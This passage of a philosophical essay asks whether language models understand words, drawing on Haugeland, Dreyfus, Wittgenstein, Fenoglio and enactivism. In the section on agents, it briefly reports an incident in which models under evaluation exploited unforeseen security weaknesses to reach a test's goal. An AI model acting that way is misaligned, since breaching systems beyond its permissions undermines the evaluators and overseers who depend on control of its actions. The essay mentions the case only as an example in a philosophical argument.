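Haugeland later gave such a reason in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis. He argued that for anything to be about something else, it must be possible to get things wrong, in a way that depends on the things themselves. Scientists achieve this by holding theories that rule out some results and then running experiments that might produce them. This works only if they care about conflicts between theory and result and will give up a whole theory if necessary. Haugeland concluded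 that "original" intentionality, the kind that does not borrow its meaning from someone else, requires beings who can take responsibility.

A thought plausibly has to be able to be wrong, but it is less clear that someone has to care when it is wrong. A proof-checking program rejects a faulty proof without caring about the error. Haugeland could answer that the program's verdict gets its meaning only from the people who built and use the program. That answer would be less convincing for a system that finds conflicts between its predictions and the evidence and revises its assumptions without being told which ones to change.

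Haugeland also said that people can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a computer has to run whatever program has the highest priority. He considered the objection that people who refuse are only following a higher-priority rule of their own, and called it "absurd, and even vile", but that is not an argument against it. Models now refuse some requests. A defender of Haugeland who says these refusals don't count because training caused them has to explain why upbringing doesn't disqualify people's refusals too.

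### The background that nobody could list

Haugeland took much of his inspiration from the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus became interested in artificial intelligence when students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told him that computers had made the theories of knowledge he taught obsolete. Researchers there were writing programs that reasoned from explicit facts and rules. Dreyfus argued that such programs could not reproduce human skill, which rests on a background that nobody can fully put into words. A learner driver may change gear at a fixed speed, but an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the car and could not write out rules for this. Any rules would also need further rules about when to apply them.

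Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave an example of the difficulty in 1960. In "The box was in the pen", most people take the pen to be a playpen, because a box would not fit inside a fountain pen. A program can store the sizes of boxes, playpens and fountain pens, but it also has to identify size as the relevant fact. If the previous sentence is "They never found the microfilm", the box might be tiny and the pen a fountain pen. A program that tries every combination of facts soon has far too many to check.

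Dreyfus thought people avoid this search because their needs make some things stand out. One chapter of his book *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) is titled "The Situation as a Function of Human Needs". A hungry person walking down a street notices the bakery without first considering every shop.

Neural networks acquired much of this background from examples, without anyone listing it. Dreyfus took the decline of rule-based programs as a victory, and *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* quotes him in 2007: "I figure I won and it's over". He was largely right that explicit rules would not be enough. But in 1988 he and his brother Stuart had also argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and emotions and had a human-like body. Language models now resolve most ambiguities of the kind Bar-Hillel described without any of these. In *The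 Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt accepts that models appear to handle relevance well, and attributes this to statistical relationships in text that often match how people understand a situation.

A defender of Dreyfus can reply that models depend indirectly on human needs. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) attributes their fluency to traces that people's lives have left in language. People mention the size of a box when it matters to them, so a model trained on their writing can learn when size is relevant. This is a good explanation, but it also supports the claim that human and machine understanding differ only in experience, because it means a learner can pick up what matters to people without sharing their needs. If learning about needs from text is a poor substitute for having them, models should do worst in situations that people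 have seldom written about.

*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) uses ideas from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger to argue for a deeper gap. A carpenter at work pays no attention to the hammer, and starts to look at it as an object only when it breaks. On this account, a language model always treats words as objects with measurable properties, never as something it uses in a life of its own. The comparison is weak evidence, because a low-level description can make any system sound detached. Neuroscientists can describe a carpenter's brain as cells exchanging electrical and chemical signals without mentioning carpentry.

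Dreyfus's idea might still explain some of the errors in the car wash question. A driver who wants a clean car has a reason to keep the car in mind, but a model has no car. The people in Rapidata's survey didn't have to wash a car that day either, and more than a quarter of them chose to walk. An experiment could compare people who are on their way to a car wash with people who only imagine it. If those with a real errand hardly ever made the mistake, that would be some evidence that having something at stake helps people notice what is relevant.

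### A lion that could talk

The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that "if a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He thought words get their meaning from their use in shared activities he called language games, such as giving orders or telling jokes. These activities depend on a form of life, his term for the ways of acting and responding that people share. On a usual reading, we could match the lion's words with its movements, but we would not share the life that gives the words their meaning.

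Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies this "with even greater force" to language models, and says that the distinction between human and artificial participants in a conversation is "not one of degree but of kind". When a person and a model talk, according to Fenoglio, three conditions hold:

- Only the person decides whether what the model writes is correct.
- Only people are accountable for what follows from it.
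- The model's words count for something only if a person takes them up.

Fenoglio relies on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping. Speakers commit themselves to what they assert, and others keep track of what each speaker is committed and entitled to. So B, who mentioned the blue car in the driveway, is committed to the car being there. Fenoglio holds that a model that writes the same sentence makes no commitment, so if the sentence is false, the mistake is not the model's own. Greater ability would not change this, because the model would still have no place in the practice.

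Wittgenstein's talking lion is a poor comparison for a model. A real lion has a life but lacks human language, which a model has a great deal of despite having no human life. Wittgenstein's remark is also about whether we would understand the lion, while the dispute about models is mostly about whether they understand us. And lions get hungry, feel pain and look after cubs, so we might understand a talking lion fairly well on those subjects.

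The argument from shared practices does not need the lion, however. Its steps are as follows.

1. Words have meaning only because people hold one another to what they say.
2. To understand words is to take part in that practice.
3. Nobody can take part without being answerable to the others.
4. Models are not answerable to anyone.
5. So models do not understand words.

The premise that models are not answerable is true in law, at least for now. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay.

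The second premise is the weakest. Words may need a shared practice to have meaning, yet someone who doesn't take part in that practice may still understand them. Coins have value only because people accept them in payment, but a child who has never bought anything can know what a coin is worth. Fenoglio says that whether models understand is secondary to where meaning arises, and much of what *Asymmetric Communication* says about responsibility can be right even if models do understand. But Fenoglio also says that models cannot understand because they do not participate, and that conclusion depends on the second premise.

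*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) points out that if understanding required the practical use of language, a simple chatbot with scripted replies would understand more than a model that reads almost as well as people do. Fenoglio's view avoids this odd result, because a scripted chatbot isn't answerable either, but it also implies that a model that can explain a contract clause by clause understands it no better than the chatbot does.

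### Promises and outsiders

Promising is a good test case because a promise is a commitment. To understand a promise, a hearer has to know that it obliges the speaker to do something, that the person who received it can release the speaker, and that some emergencies excuse breaking it. A model could get all this right in new cases without being able to make a commitment itself.

People have been in a similar position with some commitments. Until the late nineteenth century, English law mostly prevented married women from making contracts in their own names. Many of them must have understood their husbands' contracts, and Parliament did not change that understanding when it gave them the power to make their own. A supporter of Fenoglio can answer that these women made promises to friends and children, who held them to their word. The example therefore shows that people can understand a type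 of commitment they have no power to make, but not that someone who could make no commitments at all would understand one.

The same issue arises in history and anthropology. A Roman could bind himself by answering "Spondeo" ("I promise") to a formal question. A historian can explain who then owed what to whom, though nobody can take part in the practice now. In the 1920s the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of central Africa, who settled important questions by giving poison to chickens and seeing whether they died. He ran his own household by this oracle and reported that it worked as well as any other method he knew, although he did not believe in the witchcraft it was supposed to detect. Taking part evidently helped him, but the historian can explain the Roman promise without taking part, just as Collins learned to discuss physics by talking to physicists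 rather than by doing it.

These outsiders all belong to other practices. The historian makes promises at home and answers to other historians for errors. So the examples refute the claim that understanding a practice requires taking part in that practice, but not the weaker claim that it requires taking part in some practice. No human case can test the weaker claim, because everyone who can explain a promise has grown up among people who make them.

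### An agent that others could hold to its word

Engineers might one day build an artificial agent that does belong to a practice. Suppose it runs for years, pursues goals, remembers its agreements and loses its own money when it breaks one. People and other agents check its record, ask for its reasons and stop dealing with it if the reasons are bad.

Fenoglio describes present-day agents as delegated human agency, even when they have memory and tools, because people set their goals, permissions and stopping conditions. Fenoglio applies this description even to agents that act unexpectedly. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, models under evaluation found and exploited an unforeseen series of security weaknesses to reach a test's goal. Fenoglio argues that this was unsupervised execution, not autonomy, because people had set the goal and answered for the breach. Fenoglio leaves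 open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a standing of their own, but rules out that a system could acquire it by becoming more capable.

The imagined agent has experience, since it deals with others, remembers the results and suffers penalties. It also has standing, which differs from experience because other people have to grant it, as they do to companies, which can sign contracts and face lawsuits. If understanding depended on standing alone, a parliament could make a model understand promises by passing a law, even though the model would process every sentence exactly as before. That is very hard to accept, so standing alone can't separate those who understand from those who don't.

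A defender of the argument can reply that legal standing is not enough and the penalties must also matter to the agent. A fine punishes only someone who is worse off without the money. This reply is reasonable, but it shifts the question from whether others hold the agent to account to Haugeland's question of whether the agent has anything to lose. Haugeland wrote in 1979 that machines lacked personality "at present", but by 2006 he was confident that computational machines could never take responsibility. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) uses his ideas to reach the opposite conclusion, that people might eventually make computers give a damn by building in a sensitivity to time, limits and a complex world.

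### Whether only living things have anything to lose

Some philosophers and biologists hold that things can matter only to a living being. The biologist Francisco Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson developed this view as part of an approach called enactivism. Their standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar is food only because the bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself from what it takes in, and dies if it cannot. The bacterium's own activity therefore makes some things good for it and others bad, which Varela and Thompson call "sense-making". They see human understanding as a much more elaborate form of sense-making.

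A language model does not sustain itself in this way. Its weights stay on a disk whether its last answer was good or bad, and its developers chose what counts as good. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs explain its human-like text by the patterns in human language use, without attributing a mind to it.

Functionalists can accept that a bacterium has something at stake and still deny that life is required. If what matters is that a system must act to preserve itself, a robot that has to find power and repair its own parts could qualify. An enactivist may object that someone can switch the robot off and on again, whereas death is final. But many bacteria form spores that lie inactive for years and then revive. Objecting that the robot's goals come from outside doesn't help either, because the bacterium's tendencies also came from outside, through natural selection.

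Functionalists can also question how much survival has to do with reading. The bacterium has its life at stake but understands no sentences. Haugeland's friend was embarrassed but in no danger, and people care about many things that don't help them survive, such as the result of a football match. Enactivists can reply that these concerns grew out of the need to survive. That is probably true historically, but it doesn't show that a system could acquire them only that way.

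*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* notes an irony in such arguments. Philosophers used to deny that animals had minds because animals could not do things like arithmetic. Now that machines can, many deny that machines have minds because they lack the emotions and perception that animals have. This change is a reason to suspect that people adjust the standard to exclude machines, though understanding may require both kinds of capacity.

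Much depends on what it takes for something to matter to an agent. A functionalist might say that a promise matters to an agent if the agent keeps track of it for months, gives up other goals to keep it, and changes its plans when it is about to fail. Engineers could build and test such a system, and more experience might be part of what it needed. But if a promise matters only to someone who would feel bad about breaking it, no known test could show whether the system would feel that way. The feeling might also make no difference to how well the system understood what it had promised.
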